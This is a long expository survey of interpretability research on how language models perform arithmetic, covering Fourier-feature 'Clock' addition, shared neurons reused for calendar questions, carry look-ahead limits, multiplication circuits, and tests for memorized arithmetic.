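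For problems that the model solved in one format but not another, Naganna and colleagues then copied the shared neurons' activity from the successful run into the failed one. Copying about 50 neurons per layer corrected more than 97 percent of the failed bare additions and subtractions, while copying random neurons corrected almost none. They infer that the formats share a circuit and that the model fails mostly because that circuit is in the wrong state.

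The first part of this is well supported. The second is less certain, because these neurons write the answer after it has been computed, so copying them from the successful run may simply transfer the finished answer. The original failure could occur earlier, for example in the attention heads that bring the numbers to the last position, which the study did not examine.

Shared neurons also may not follow the same rule in every format, and the evidence that they do is weaker than the evidence that the formats use the same neurons. For subtraction in Llama 3 8B, only 23.5 percent of the shared neurons had exactly the same set of heuristic types in all three formats, compared with 53.9 percent for addition and an average of 30.6 percent over the four operators. Random labels would give only about 1 percent for subtraction, however, and the sets that weren't identical still overlapped substantially.

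Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, compared connections between model components instead of single neurons. In five models, they found similar circuits for calculating "2 * 1 + 3" and "two times one plus three". Converting the same expression from numerals into words, without calculating it, mostly used different connections. So the circuit seems to depend more on the task than on the symbols in the prompt. Circuits for longer word problems fell in between, but Llama 3.1 8B solved only 11.4 percent of those problems and Qwen3-8B 36.8 percent, so that result is hard to interpret.

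In the same study, Kisako and colleagues asked models which part of an expression such as "6 + 2 * 5" to calculate first. Neither the circuit for answering this question nor the circuit for doing the calculation could fully perform the other's task. The researchers suspect that the models don't work through such expressions one operation at a time, and may handle several terms at once with memorized results or heuristics.

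## Six months after August: one addition mechanism shared across tasks

Llama 3.1 8B can answer "What month is six months after August?" with "February" in one forward pass. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, published in May 2026, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues conclude that the model turns August into 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 into February. It does the addition with the same neurons it uses for "6+8=". Engels and colleagues had already found that language models represent the months on a circle, but in this account the model doesn't get its answer by moving six steps around it. The neurons that do the addition use circles that follow the decimal system instead.

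### A number as a set of positions on circles

A circle with period T places the number n at the point

(cos 2πn/T, sin 2πn/T)

On a circle with period T, n and n + T share the same point, so the position gives only the remainder after dividing n by T. For example, 4, 14 and 24 share a point on the circle with period 10. Researchers call the coordinates of these points Fourier features.

Adding two numbers then amounts to adding their angles. For 6 + 8, the angles are:

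| Period | Angle of 6 | Angle of 8 | Angle of the sum | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 0° | 0° | 0 |
| 5 | 72° | 216° | 288° | 4 |
| 10 | 216° | 288° | 504°, the same as 144° | 4 |

These are the positions of 14, but also those of 4 and 24, because the three circles together determine only the last digit. A circle with period 100 separates 14 from 24 by 36 degrees, but it separates 14 from 15 by only 3.6 degrees, so a little noise could confuse them. The circle with period 2 puts 14 and 15 on opposite sides. *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, an explainer from Goodfire, where many of the researchers work, suggests that this is why the model has circles with short periods as well as long ones, but treats the question as open. Claude 3.5 Haiku similarly combines a rough estimate with an exact last digit.

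### The Clock account

Zhou and colleagues showed in 2024 that a version of GPT-2 with extra training on addition depends on Fourier features, and they had preliminary evidence for larger models. That is the summary given by Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, who then studied GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They proposed that the models represent a number a as

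helix(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/T₁), sin(2πa/T₁), …, cos(2πa/T₄), sin(2πa/T₄)]

where the four periods are 2, 5, 10 and 100, and C is a matrix fitted to the model's activations. The first term is a straight line, and a line combined with a circle makes a helix, the shape of a spring.

To test this, they patched the formula's output into GPT-J in place of the real activation for the first number. The real activation raised the score of the correct answer by up to 8.34, the nine-term helix by 7.21, and a polynomial with the same number of terms by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no causal effect, so the formula's flexibility alone doesn't explain the result.

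Kantamneni and Tegmark call the procedure the "Clock", a name other researchers had given to a method found in small networks trained on modular addition. In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the helices for a and b to the last token. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for a + b, and those in layers 19 to 27 convert it into scores for the possible answers.

The building step is the least certain part. Adding angles requires products, as in

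cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y

and Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate this computation in the model. Other networks get the same result in a different way, known as the "Pizza" algorithm. In Llama 3.1 8B the helix for the sum also had less influence on the answer than in the other two models.

The evidence is more complete for networks trained only on modular arithmetic. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) kept only the average and five Fourier components of the MLP activity in such networks. The networks still solved the task with these components and failed without them.

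### August to 8, 14 to February

Feucht and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B every combination of a month and an offset from one to twenty-four months, and it answered 65 percent correctly. With the months numbered 1 to 12, the model made no mistakes when the month's number plus the offset was at most 12, but got only 55 percent right when the sum was larger. If the model rotated around a circle of months, four months after November should be no harder than four months after January.

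The researchers then used learned subspace swaps to find where the model combines the two inputs. For example, if the base is "two months after April" and the donor is "six months after October", swapping only the starting month should produce December, two months after October. Just before the MLP of layer 18, at the last token, this worked in 93 percent of test pairs, and swapping only the offset worked in 98 percent. Just after that MLP, success with the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points, and swapping the answer itself became possible, working in 85 percent of pairs. The same change occurred at the same layer for weekdays, hours and plain sums.

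This shows where the computation happens but not how it works, since a model that rotated around the months could also do so in layer 18. Patching between tasks is more informative. When the researchers patched activity from "6+8=" into a question about months, changing only the subspaces they had found, the model tended to answer "February". For months, these patches succeeded about as often as the model correctly answers ordinary questions with the same sums. Across all three calendar and clock tasks, the success rate at layer 18 was at least 40 percent.

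The best evidence that the model has a number at this point, and not yet a month, comes from patching in the other direction. Patching activity from "six months after August" into an unrelated sum made the model output 14. Sums of 3 and 15 both lead to March, so a model that had already found the month could no longer distinguish them, but the patched outputs still differed. The patch never raised the probability of a month, and it produced the expected sum in over 60 percent of cases, including outputs that were exactly 100 too high.

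The researchers also patched from questions that the model had answered wrongly. For "twenty months after October", the sum is 30 and the answer is June. In 63 percent of these interventions, the output was the correct sum, so the model often adds correctly and then fails to convert the result into a month. Feucht and colleagues did not examine how the conversion works, but they found that the model is worse at explicit questions such as "What is (6 + 8) mod 12?" than at calendar questions over the same range.

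### The 28 shared neurons

Feucht and colleagues looked for the neurons that do the adding by measuring how much of each layer 18 neuron's output lies in the subspace for the sum. They chose a cut-off by eye and kept 28 neurons, or 0.2 percent of the layer's MLP. The same procedure selected 16 neurons for months, 15 for weekdays and 26 for hours, and all but one of these neurons were among the 28.

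Setting the 28 neurons to zero lowered accuracy from 95 to 24 percent on plain sums, and from 81 to 37 percent on month problems with offsets of up to a year. Keeping them and zeroing every other MLP neuron in the layer left accuracy at 86 percent on sums and 78 percent on months. Most of the new errors on plain sums occurred when both numbers were large, so the selection probably missed some neurons with long periods. The 24 percent accuracy is far above chance, which suggests that other parts of the model can do some of the addition.

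The neurons fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and each group writes to the circle with its own period. One neuron with period 10 responds the same way to seven hours after 06:00, seven months after June, and seventeen hours after 16:00. Each neuron's output is like an arrow on its group's circle, and the arrow is longer when the neuron fires more strongly. For "four hours after 18:00", the arrows in the period-5 group add up to one that points roughly at 2, the remainder when the sum, 22, is divided by 5.

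Angle addition needs a product, and the design of Llama's neurons may provide part of it. Each Llama neuron multiplies two weighted sums of its inputs, whereas each GPT-J neuron has only one weighted sum. On questions about hours, 17 of the 28 neurons have one factor that depends mainly on the starting time and another that depends mainly on the number of hours to add. On plain sums, however, both factors depend on both numbers.

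Two of the neurons track whether the sum is odd or even. Removing only these two moved probability from the correct answer to the numbers immediately above and below it. Removing a cluster for even sums had a similar effect in an earlier study of the same model.

### Steering, echoes and weekdays

The circles can control the model's answer, but it is less clear how much they normally affect it. Feucht and colleagues trained probes to find the circles on plain sums, then used them to set a new sum in calendar questions. Changing the sum in "four months after March" from 7 to 6 should produce June. This worked on average, but only after they enlarged the positions on the circles to ten times their natural magnitude. Even then, the method mostly failed on "three months after January" but worked well on "seven months after January". Goodfire describes the account as compelling but incomplete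 for this reason. The patches between tasks are better evidence because they transferred activity at its natural strength.

Patching activity from a month question into a plain sum raised the probability of 114 as well as 14, and sometimes made 114 the most likely answer. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model leaves the hundreds place unspecified in calendar questions because it never needs it there, but they did not test this. All six periods divide 100, so 14 and 114 have the same position on every circle, and something other than the circles must normally distinguish them.

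Weekdays don't fit as neatly as months. The sums from weekday questions were four too high, as if Monday were 5, but the steering experiments worked best with Saturday as 0. The researchers say they don't understand how the model numbers the days.

### From a sum to written digits

After computing a sum, a model still has to turn it into text. Yan (2026), in *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3*, studied this stage in Llama 3 8B, using three-digit sums that the model outputs as a single token. Replacing the last token's activity with activity from another problem had no effect on the answer up to layer 16, but from layer 17 on it always produced the other problem's answer. Switching off all attention from layer 18 on left accuracy almost unchanged, so by then the last token holds all the information needed to produce the answer.

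Yan then edited single digits. To change 423 to 453, for example, Yan subtracted a direction for "tens digit 2" from the residual stream and added one for "tens digit 5". Directions learned from sums in the four hundreds work for other sums in that range, but directions learned from sums with a different hundreds digit mostly fail. Applying a rotation learned from the data to these directions largely restores the effect, while a random rotation does not. The model therefore has no single direction that represents "tens digit 5" in every sum.

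Many newer models write numbers one digit at a time, and the circles may explain less in these models. In *Beyond the Readout*, Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) learned a 22-dimensional subspace that controls the answer in Gemma 4 12B. The 11 directions in it that best matched Fourier features recovered only 23 percent of the subspace's effect, compared with 84 percent in Llama 3.1 8B.

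Gemma nevertheless seems to represent the whole number before writing any of it. Nine of the 22 dimensions determine the digit it is about to write, and the other 13 have little effect on it. Juan and colleagues swapped those 13 between numbers that share a first digit, such as 52 and 57. The first digit stayed the same, and the second changed to match the other number in 78 percent of cases. The model's thinking mode was off. Writing a two-digit answer takes two forward passes, and some information about the second digit is evidently available during the first pass.

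*The Shape of Addition* deals with longer sums, in which Qwen3-4B adds three ten-digit numbers and writes the result digit by digit. Its activations in the last layer form clusters by output digit, and within each cluster they vary with the carry. The carry appears to be a matter of degree. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens column adds up to 14 and the ones column to 11, so the amount pressing on the hundreds column is

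14/10 + 11/100 = 1.51

and the carry is the whole part, 1. The researchers found that the activations shift gradually with this amount, and they attribute errors to noise that pushes it past a whole number. The evidence for this comes mainly from probes and two-dimensional maps of the activations. If it is right, the model estimates the carry from the approximate size of what lies to the right, without working through the columns one by one.

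### A bag of heuristics or an algorithm

Nikankin and colleagues concluded that language models do arithmetic with a bag of heuristics, while Kantamneni and Tegmark concluded that they use an algorithm. Both teams studied GPT-J and Pythia 6.9B, so a difference between models can't explain the disagreement.

Much of the difference between the heuristic and periodic accounts comes from describing the same neurons in different ways. A neuron that is active for even sums follows one of Nikankin and colleagues' remainder rules and also has period 2. A neuron with period 100 looks like a range rule if the plot covers only sums up to 100, because it is active over a single stretch. Removing either neuron would hurt the answers it supports, so the ablation results for heuristic neurons are compatible with both accounts. Reuse across tasks doesn't distinguish the accounts either, because Naganna and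 colleagues found that symbols, word problems and code also share heuristic neurons.

An algorithm differs from a loose collection of useful rules because its rules form a system. The rules in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B do form a system, at least for the sums tested. The neurons divide into groups by period, each group works out the sum for its own circle, and the circles together narrow down the number. "Algorithm" is therefore a reasonable word for this part of the model, even though nobody has worked out every step.

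But the circles don't account for all the heuristic neurons. Detecting whether a result is divisible by 8 requires a period of 8, which is not among the six. The neuron in Llama 3 8B that responds to sums from about 240 to 300 is hard to explain with a period of 100, because it would then also respond to sums from 140 to 200. That neuron is in layer 31, close to the output, so it may be responding to a sum that earlier layers have already computed. In that case, the middle layers would use something like the Clock and the last layers something more like a bag of heuristics. No study has followed both kinds of neuron through the same sums to check this.

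### What each account predicts for unseen numbers

The dispute matters in practice for sums that were absent from the training data. If a model adds positions on circles, it should handle a new pair of numbers as well as a familiar one, provided it places both accurately, and its errors should depend on how precisely it represents them. If it relies on separate rules, its success should depend on how many of them cover the new pair, and accuracy should be patchy where training examples were scarce. But a model with enough rules would also get many unseen sums right, because a rule about even numbers, for example, applies to new even numbers too.

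Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the helix also fit numbers they had left out when fitting it. This supports their description of how the model represents numbers, but it doesn't test the prediction about new sums, because the model had already seen those numbers.

*Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (Barman, Naim and Asher, 2026) provides a closer test, using models whose training included additions only up to a certain length. Their accuracy was almost perfect up to that length and collapsed beyond it. Six remedies from the literature moved the point of collapse, some a long way, but none eliminated the collapse. This is strong evidence that the models had not learned a rule for addition that works at any length. It is weaker evidence against the Clock, which was proposed for numbers that fit in one token. A model with circles only up to period 100 would also fail on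 long numbers unless it had some way of combining their parts.

Correct answers alone don't reveal the rule that produced them. Barman and colleagues illustrate this with the philosopher Saul Kripke's "quus", an operation that matches addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. Knowing how a model computes its answers gives a reason to expect it to succeed on one range of numbers and fail on another.

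Errors on longer sums can also be a sign that a model has changed methods. In *A model of errors in transformers* (2026), one formula described how the accuracy of DeepSeek and Gemini Flash declined as the numbers got longer. Gemini Pro's errors were erratic and fit the formula only when the prompt made it follow a fixed digit-by-digit procedure and write out each step. The researchers suspect that Gemini Pro otherwise switches methods depending on the length, though they looked only at its outputs.

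Tests in base 9, which a later section covers, change the rule but keep the digits familiar. A more direct way to settle the question, which none of these studies tried, would be to withhold certain pairs of numbers from a model's training and then see whether it adds them correctly and whether it uses the same circles to do so.

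## Multiplying two four-digit numbers: carries and partial products

A model that outputs its answer as a single token settles all the digits at once. Longer answers take several tokens, which the model writes from left to right, but carries move from right to left. To get the first digit right, the model must therefore account for the ones column before it writes anything. In 4445 + 5555 = 10000, the ones add up to 10 and carry 1, and the carry passes through every other column because each adds up to 9. With 4444 in place of 4445, the answer would be 9999.

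Multiplication is harder still, since most digits of a product depend on several pairs of digits as well as on a carry.

### How many columns ahead a model looks

Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, trained a transformer with one layer and three attention heads to add five-digit numbers, then worked out how it does so. The model does no useful computation before the equals sign, then computes one digit of the answer per forward pass. For a typical digit, one head adds the two digits in that column and ignores carries. Another checks whether the next column to the right produces a carry or adds up to exactly 9, and the third checks the column after that for a carry. The MLP then combines the three results. On sums without carries, ablating the head that adds the column raised the model's loss from 0.05 to 3.7. Ablating either of the other two raised it only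 to 0.08, which is consistent with those heads handling carries.

So this model computes each carry from only the two columns to the right. That is enough for 45 + 55 = 100 but not for 445 + 555 = 1000, and the model is indeed unreliable on sums like the second. Applied exactly, its procedure gives 9000 for 4445 + 5555 instead of 10000. The hundreds and tens digits each add up to 9, so the procedure carries nothing into the thousands column and writes 9 there.

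Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, got better results by adding a second or third layer and putting many more long chains of carries into the training data. Of their 46 models, which handle addition, subtraction or both, 29 made fewer than ten errors in a million problems. The accurate addition models can do sums like 555555555 + 444444448 = 1000000003. They sort columns into those that certainly carry, those that certainly don't, and those whose digits add up to 9, which carry only if the column to their right does. In 4445 + 5555, the ones column carries, so the three uncertain columns to its left do too.

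The evidence for this account is causal. Changing only the carry that decides a chain changed exactly the answer digit it should affect. In one five-digit model, Quirke and colleagues kept 48 of 152 components, replaced the rest with averages, and retained 94 percent of the accuracy, or 62 percent under a harsher form of ablation. A random set of 48 retained none. Kruthoff (2024), in *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers*, also found that small transformers add and carry in different parts of the network, but the evidence for this in three 7-billion-parameter language models was only suggestive.

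Language models that learned arithmetic from ordinary text seem to look less far ahead. *The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025) proposes that Mistral 7B, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B anticipate carries using only the next column to the right. For the hundreds digit of 147 + 255 = 402, such a model would use only the tens column. There, 4 + 5 = 9 produces a carry only if the units column does, so the model would have to guess. If it guesses wrong, the answer starts with 3 instead of 4.

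Two kinds of evidence support this. While Gemma and Mistral were producing the hundreds digit, a linear probe identified the answer's ones digit less than 24 percent of the time, compared with about 10 percent for guessing. The other evidence comes from five sets of 100 sums with different carry patterns. Both models did well on the first digit unless the tens added up to 9, in which case they struggled whether or not the ones produced a carry. Llama 3 writes three digits per token, so the comparable test used six-digit numbers. It handled carries from the hundreds into the thousands, but often missed carries that started in the tens and had to pass through the hundreds.

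The numerical fit is less exact than it looks. Baeumel and colleagues calculate that a model following their rule would get the first digit right 97.4 percent of the time when adding two numbers. They measured 97.1 percent for Gemma and 94.6 percent for Mistral, or 98.0 and 97.5 percent with a worked example in the prompt. But their calculation treats the 19 possible sums of two digits as equally common. With random digits, 9 is the most common sum, at one in ten, so a model that guessed whenever the sum was 9 would score about 95 percent. Gemma did better than that, and with the worked example it must have got about 80 percent of those cases right.

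*The Shape of Addition* describes the carry in a later model as a graded quantity, which would explain both the errors and the better-than-chance guesses. By its formula, the carry into the hundreds column is 9/10 + 12/100 = 1.02 for 147 + 255, just above the threshold of 1, and 0.98 for 147 + 251, just below it. A noisy estimate would produce errors mainly when the value is this close to the threshold, and even then less than half the time. Nobody has tested this explanation on Gemma or Mistral.

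Adding more numbers makes the carry uncertain more often. With four numbers, the carry can be as high as 3, and the tens digits alone don't determine it in about 30 percent of random sums. Gemma and Mistral's accuracy on the first digit fell roughly as much as the one-column rule predicts, and somewhat more with eight or more numbers.

### Column sums, carries and running sums

Long multiplication pairs every digit of one number with every digit of the other. Write the numbers as a and b, with a₀ and b₀ for the ones digits, a₁ and b₁ for the tens, and so on. Each pair gives a partial product aᵢ·bⱼ, which belongs to column i + j. The calculation for column k is then

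sₖ = the sum of all aᵢ·bⱼ with i + j = k

tₖ = sₖ + rₖ₋₁

cₖ = the last digit of tₖ

rₖ = tₖ without its last digit

where sₖ is the column sum, rₖ the carry, tₖ the running sum and cₖ the digit of the answer. The running sum matters most here, because it determines both the digit to write and the amount to carry. For 47 × 86 = 4042:

| Column | Partial products | Column sum | Carry in | Running sum | Digit | Carry out |
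|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ones | 7·6 | 42 | 0 | 42 | 2 | 4 |
| Tens | 4·6 + 7·8 | 80 | 4 | 84 | 4 | 8 |
| Hundreds | 4·8 | 32 | 8 | 40 | 0 | 4 |
| Thousands | none | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

Multiplying two four-digit numbers produces 16 partial products. The eight columns of the answer, starting from the ones, contain 1, 2, 3, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 of them. The thousands column has the most, and its digit also depends, through the carry, on the six partial products in the columns to its right.

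The first and last digits of the product are easier to compute than the middle ones. The last digit depends only on a₀·b₀, and the first usually follows from the approximate size of the two numbers. A rough estimate and an exact last digit are enough to determine 36 + 59, but not most digits of an eight-digit product. This may be why language models reliably predicted the first digit of a product but had trouble with the rest in work by Gambardella and colleagues (2024), cited by Baeumel and colleagues.

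### Training on steps that gradually disappear

*Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (Bai, Pres and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of how a transformer multiplies. It compares two small models that differ only in how they were trained. Both have two layers with four attention heads each, and both learned from the same 80,800 problems multiplying two four-digit numbers.

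Both also read and write the ones digit first, so the look-ahead problem does not arise. When the model gets to a column, it has already written every digit to the right of it, but it still needs the carry. When adding two numbers, it can work out the carry from the last digit it wrote and the two digits above it. In multiplication, those digits aren't enough. In 47 × 86, for example, the model writes a 4 in the tens column and carries an 8, which isn't written anywhere. It has to have stored the 8 or be able to work it out again.

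One model received ordinary fine-tuning on problems and answers alone. The other was trained with a method called implicit chain of thought. Its training problems at first had the steps of long multiplication written out before the answer. For 12 × 34, these steps would be the partial products 48 and 360 and their total, 408. After every pass through the training data, the researchers deleted eight more tokens from the beginning of the steps, until only the problem and the answer remained.

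The model trained on disappearing steps got 100 percent of 1,000 unseen problems right without writing any steps. The ordinary model got about 1 percent right, and a larger one with 12 layers and eight heads did no better. The ordinary model got about 81 percent of individual digits right, so a test that gave credit for each correct digit would have made it look fairly competent.

Bai and colleagues tested which input digits each model uses by changing one digit of a problem at a time and measuring how much the scores for each answer digit moved. In the successful model, each answer digit responded to the input digits it should depend on, but in the ordinary model, the middle answer digits did not respond properly to the lower digits of the two numbers.

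### Storing and retrieving partial products

The successful model's attention patterns suggest that it stores pairs of digits in the first layer and retrieves them in the second. Each first-layer head attends to one digit from each number and writes the result to the residual stream at the current token position. This happens at many positions, including the later digits of the second number, the separators before the answer and the answer digits already written. When the model is about to write a new digit, second-layer heads attend to the positions that hold the pairs needed for it.

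The hundreds digit, for example, requires a₂·b₀, a₁·b₁ and a₀·b₂, plus a carry that depends on the three partial products further right. At the position of b₂, one first-layer head has attended to a₁ and b₁, and another to a₀ and b₂. At the position of b₀, heads have attended to a₂ and b₀. The second-layer heads then attend to these positions and to the position that holds the digit pairs for the carry. These links form a tree with the input digits as its leaves and the new digit at its root.

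"Partial product" is a loose description of what the heads store. A head that divides its attention between a 7 and an 8 outputs

α·A₇ + (1 − α)·B₈

where A₇ and B₈ are the vectors it reads from the two digits and α is the share of its attention that goes to the first. This is a weighted sum, so it records which two digits met, but it isn't yet 56. The conversion to 56 must happen somewhere else, most likely in the MLPs, and Bai and colleagues describe their account as a partial one.

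They also trained linear probes to read the running sum from the second layer, between its attention heads and its MLP. The probes were much more accurate on the successful model than on the ordinary one. The successful model represents digits partly by position on circles, as larger models do. A formula with periods of 2, 5 and 10 accounts for 99 percent of the variation in its final layer in the median case, and for 84 percent in its input vectors. The formula would account for about 56 percent even on random values, because it has six terms and only ten digits to fit, which makes these figures less impressive.

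These results are consistent with the model storing pairs of digits and adding them up in a running sum. But the researchers did not patch or ablate the stored values, so the evidence that the model uses them comes from its attention patterns and from probes.

### Why ordinary training stalls

Under ordinary fine-tuning, the model quickly learned the two lowest digits and the highest one. It learned the hundreds digit some time later, but never learned the four digits from the thousands to the millions. Those four became the only remaining source of error. Training kept adjusting the model in response to them, but their loss stopped falling. Bai and colleagues conclude that the model had reached a local optimum, a state that small adjustments do not improve. The larger model stalled in the same way.

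A plausible reason, which the study does not test, is that a partly correct method barely improves the model's predictions. A model that combines three of the four partial products in the thousands column still has little information about the last digit of their total. It would have to learn most of the method before any part of it helped. The disappearing steps avoid this by teaching the model each part while the intermediate results are still written out.

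If the missing piece is the running sum, then teaching the running sum directly should be enough. To test this, the researchers attached a simple linear readout to two attention heads in the second layer and penalized the model whenever the readout missed the running sum:

total loss = loss on the answer + λ · (average squared error on the running sums)

Here λ is the weight on the second term. With this auxiliary loss, the same two-layer model reached 99 percent accuracy without training on any written steps. As before, it learned the lowest and highest digits first, then worked inwards. It learned the hundred-thousands digit last. That digit has only two partial products of its own but depends on 13 others through the carry, so a digit's difficulty depends on more than the number of partial products in its column.

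This is the strongest result in the study because it shows that supplying one particular quantity can overcome the stall. The two successful models may still multiply differently. The model with the auxiliary loss builds a similar tree, but it also has a head that attends to all the required digits at once.

### Whether the distance is in the task or the format

Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, argues that a model has to combine distant digits only because it receives the two numbers as a single row of symbols and has a fixed number of layers in which to process them. Long multiplication on paper never involves more than a few neighbouring digits at a time, so Wei rejects the diagnosis that multiplication is hard because distant digits have to be combined.

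Wei places the products of two binary numbers' digits in a grid, with aᵢ·bⱼ in row i and column j. At every step, the values move diagonally towards the first column, where they add up and pass carries to the next cell. Each cell needs information only from its immediate neighbours. A network with 321 parameters learned this rule from numbers of two to six bits. It then multiplied numbers of up to 4,096 bits without an error, in tests of 50 to 200 pairs at each length.

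That is far better than any transformer mentioned so far, but the grid encoding completes part of the calculation in advance. Filling a cell with aᵢ·bⱼ requires combining two digits that may lie at opposite ends of the input, and the encoding does this for every pair before the network starts. In Bai and colleagues' model, the first layer's attention heads bring the digits together. Wei's network only has to add and carry. It also gets more help in training, since it learns from intermediate states of the calculation, each paired with the correct next state. This is closer to training with the auxiliary loss or written steps than to learning from problems and answers.

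The new format also needs the right kind of network. Wei gave the same grid and the same kind of training to five other networks, three of them transformers, and all five failed on numbers longer than those in training. According to the paper, each had learned to predict a single step perfectly and failed only when it had to repeat the step many times. This is hard to believe for two of the five, because one sees only a single cell at a time and the other has no information about where the cells are, so neither could know which value is about to arrive from the neighboring cell. Wei concludes that format and network have to suit each other. The experiments support that for binary numbers, the only kind they cover.

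Much of the disagreement comes from two meanings of "long-range dependency". It can mean that a single step must use information from far away. Wei is right that multiplication doesn't require this, provided the network may take more steps for longer numbers. The term can also mean that a digit of the answer depends on distant digits of the question, which no format can change. On a grid, the first digit of 4445 + 5555 would still depend on the last column, though the carry would need more steps to reach the first digit.

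Language models read numbers as a sequence and have a fixed depth, and both make multiplication difficult for them. Written steps help much as Wei's grid does, by recording the partial products and allowing more passes for longer numbers.

The title of Bai and colleagues' paper is also too broad. Wei cites Qiu and colleagues (2024), who raised a transformer's accuracy on products of two five-digit numbers from 0 to 99.9 percent by combining training techniques such as reversing the answer and starting with short problems. Transformers can therefore learn fixed-length multiplication from a row of digits, and the 1 percent result applies to one common way of training them.

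### Accuracy with and without written steps

Researchers have long held that language models can't do long multiplication. Baeumel and colleagues cite several studies of models' trouble with arithmetic, including *Faith and Fate* by Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), which examined the limits of transformers on tasks that combine several parts. Bai and colleagues say that GPT-4 and a 90-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 fail to multiply two four-digit numbers. In May 2026, *On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought* still described models as generally unable to multiply multi-digit numbers without written steps.

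Several recent models can multiply two four-digit numbers without writing out steps, which GPT-4 reportedly could not do. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) tested 13 models on 1,000 such problems, with ten solved examples in the prompt and no written steps. Accuracy ranged from 31.5 percent for GLM-4.7 to 99.3 percent for Qwen3.5-397B. GPT-5.5 got 98.5 percent, Gemini 3 Flash 96.0, Llama 4 Maverick 77.0 and Claude Opus 4.5 71.8. Baherwani and colleagues warn against reading these figures as a ranking, because they reached the models through outside providers whose settings they could not control. They also had less control over the form of the answer for some models, including GPT-5.5. The scores don't show whether these models store and retrieve pairs of digits as the small trained model does.

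Models still make more errors as numbers get longer. In *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs*, Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak (2026) tested Gemini, Qwen, OpenAI and xAI models on 10,000 products presented as text, images and, where possible, speech. They measured difficulty as the total number of digits times the number of nonzero digits, which gives 64 for two four-digit numbers without zeros and 100 for two five-digit ones. Accuracy fell steeply as this number rose and was often close to zero above 100. The models could read the numbers almost perfectly in every format, so most of the errors were in the calculation. The benchmark doesn't vary how much working the models write out.

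Models multiply much more accurately when they write out the steps. In *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025), no model without extended reasoning scored above 60 percent on multiplication, using a measure based on relative error. Models that reasoned at length did better, but they used between 5,000 and 30,000 tokens on a single calculation.

*How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) shows how training can bring out this ability. Models that saw the steps of long multiplication in every training example soon learned to multiply. When only 10 or 25 percent of the examples contained steps, accuracy stayed near zero if the model always chose its most likely next token. In some runs, sampling tokens according to their probabilities instead raised accuracy to about the share of examples with steps. The model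 could apparently already multiply when it wrote the steps. Reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, then raised accuracy to 100 percent, presumably by making the model write the steps every time.

Even when a model writes out its steps, it still does many small calculations in single forward passes, and any of these can fail. *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) gives an example in which Qwen3-8B was told to work out 62 × 79 by long multiplication. It correctly wrote the partial products, 558 and 4340, but added them to get 4858 instead of 4898. No column of that sum produces a carry, so limited look-ahead can't be the cause.

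## The same sum in base 9: tests for memorized arithmetic

A model that gets a small calculation right may have computed the result or recalled it from training. Two studies from 2022 and 2023 tried to distinguish the two using only the models' answers. One compared numbers common in the training data with rarer ones. The other changed the number base, so that familiar digits have an unfamiliar sum. The models in both studies are now obsolete, but researchers still use the tests.

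### Common and rare numbers

A model that has learned to multiply should do about as well with 23 as with 24, even if one appears more often in its training data. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, tested this on GPT-J and the smaller GPT-Neo 1.3B and 2.7B. All three were trained on the Pile, a public 800-gigabyte collection of English text, so the researchers could count how often each whole number of up to six digits occurs in it. They also counted how often two numbers occur within five words of each other, such as 23 and 414, which is 23 × 18.

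The questions had the form "What is 23 times 18?", with a first number below 100 and a second from 1 to 50. The models answered without written steps, after up to 16 solved examples. The researchers then ranked the first numbers by frequency and computed a performance gap:

Δ = accuracy on the most common 10 percent − accuracy on the rarest 10 percent

With two examples in the prompt, GPT-J got 88.2 percent of additions right, with a gap of 16.8 percentage points, and 35.9 percent of multiplications right, with a gap of 77.6 points. Ranking the problems by how often the first number occurs near the answer widened the gaps to 21.9 and 89.9 points.

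Part of the multiplication gap would probably exist regardless of the training data, because small and round numbers, which are common in text, are also easy to multiply by. The top group contains only about ten numbers, probably including most of the single digits. Comparing 23 with 24 avoids the difference in size, and GPT-J's accuracy still differed by more than 20 points between them. But the two aren't equally hard, since multiples of 24 can end in only five digits, while multiples of 23 can end in any of the ten. Razeghi and colleagues make no causal claim and acknowledge that they may have missed such factors.

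If frequency does matter, there are at least three possible reasons. The model may have memorized 24 × 18 = 432 because it appeared often in training. It may compute the product, but represent 24 more accurately because that number was common in training. Or it may use rules, such as those in heuristic neurons, that training has tuned better for common numbers. The model has memorized the answer only in the first case. The wider gap for numbers that occur near their answers is not clear evidence of memorization, because that ranking sorts individual problems and so can also fill the top group with problems whose second number is small.

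The test also stops working when a model is too accurate. GPT-J converted decades to years, which only requires adding a zero, with 99.6 percent accuracy after eight examples, and the gap disappeared. A current model that gets every two-digit sum right would also show no gap, even if it had memorized all of them. Even the "rare" numbers in this study occur millions of times in the Pile, so the model had plenty of opportunity to memorize. Repeating the test today would require longer numbers.

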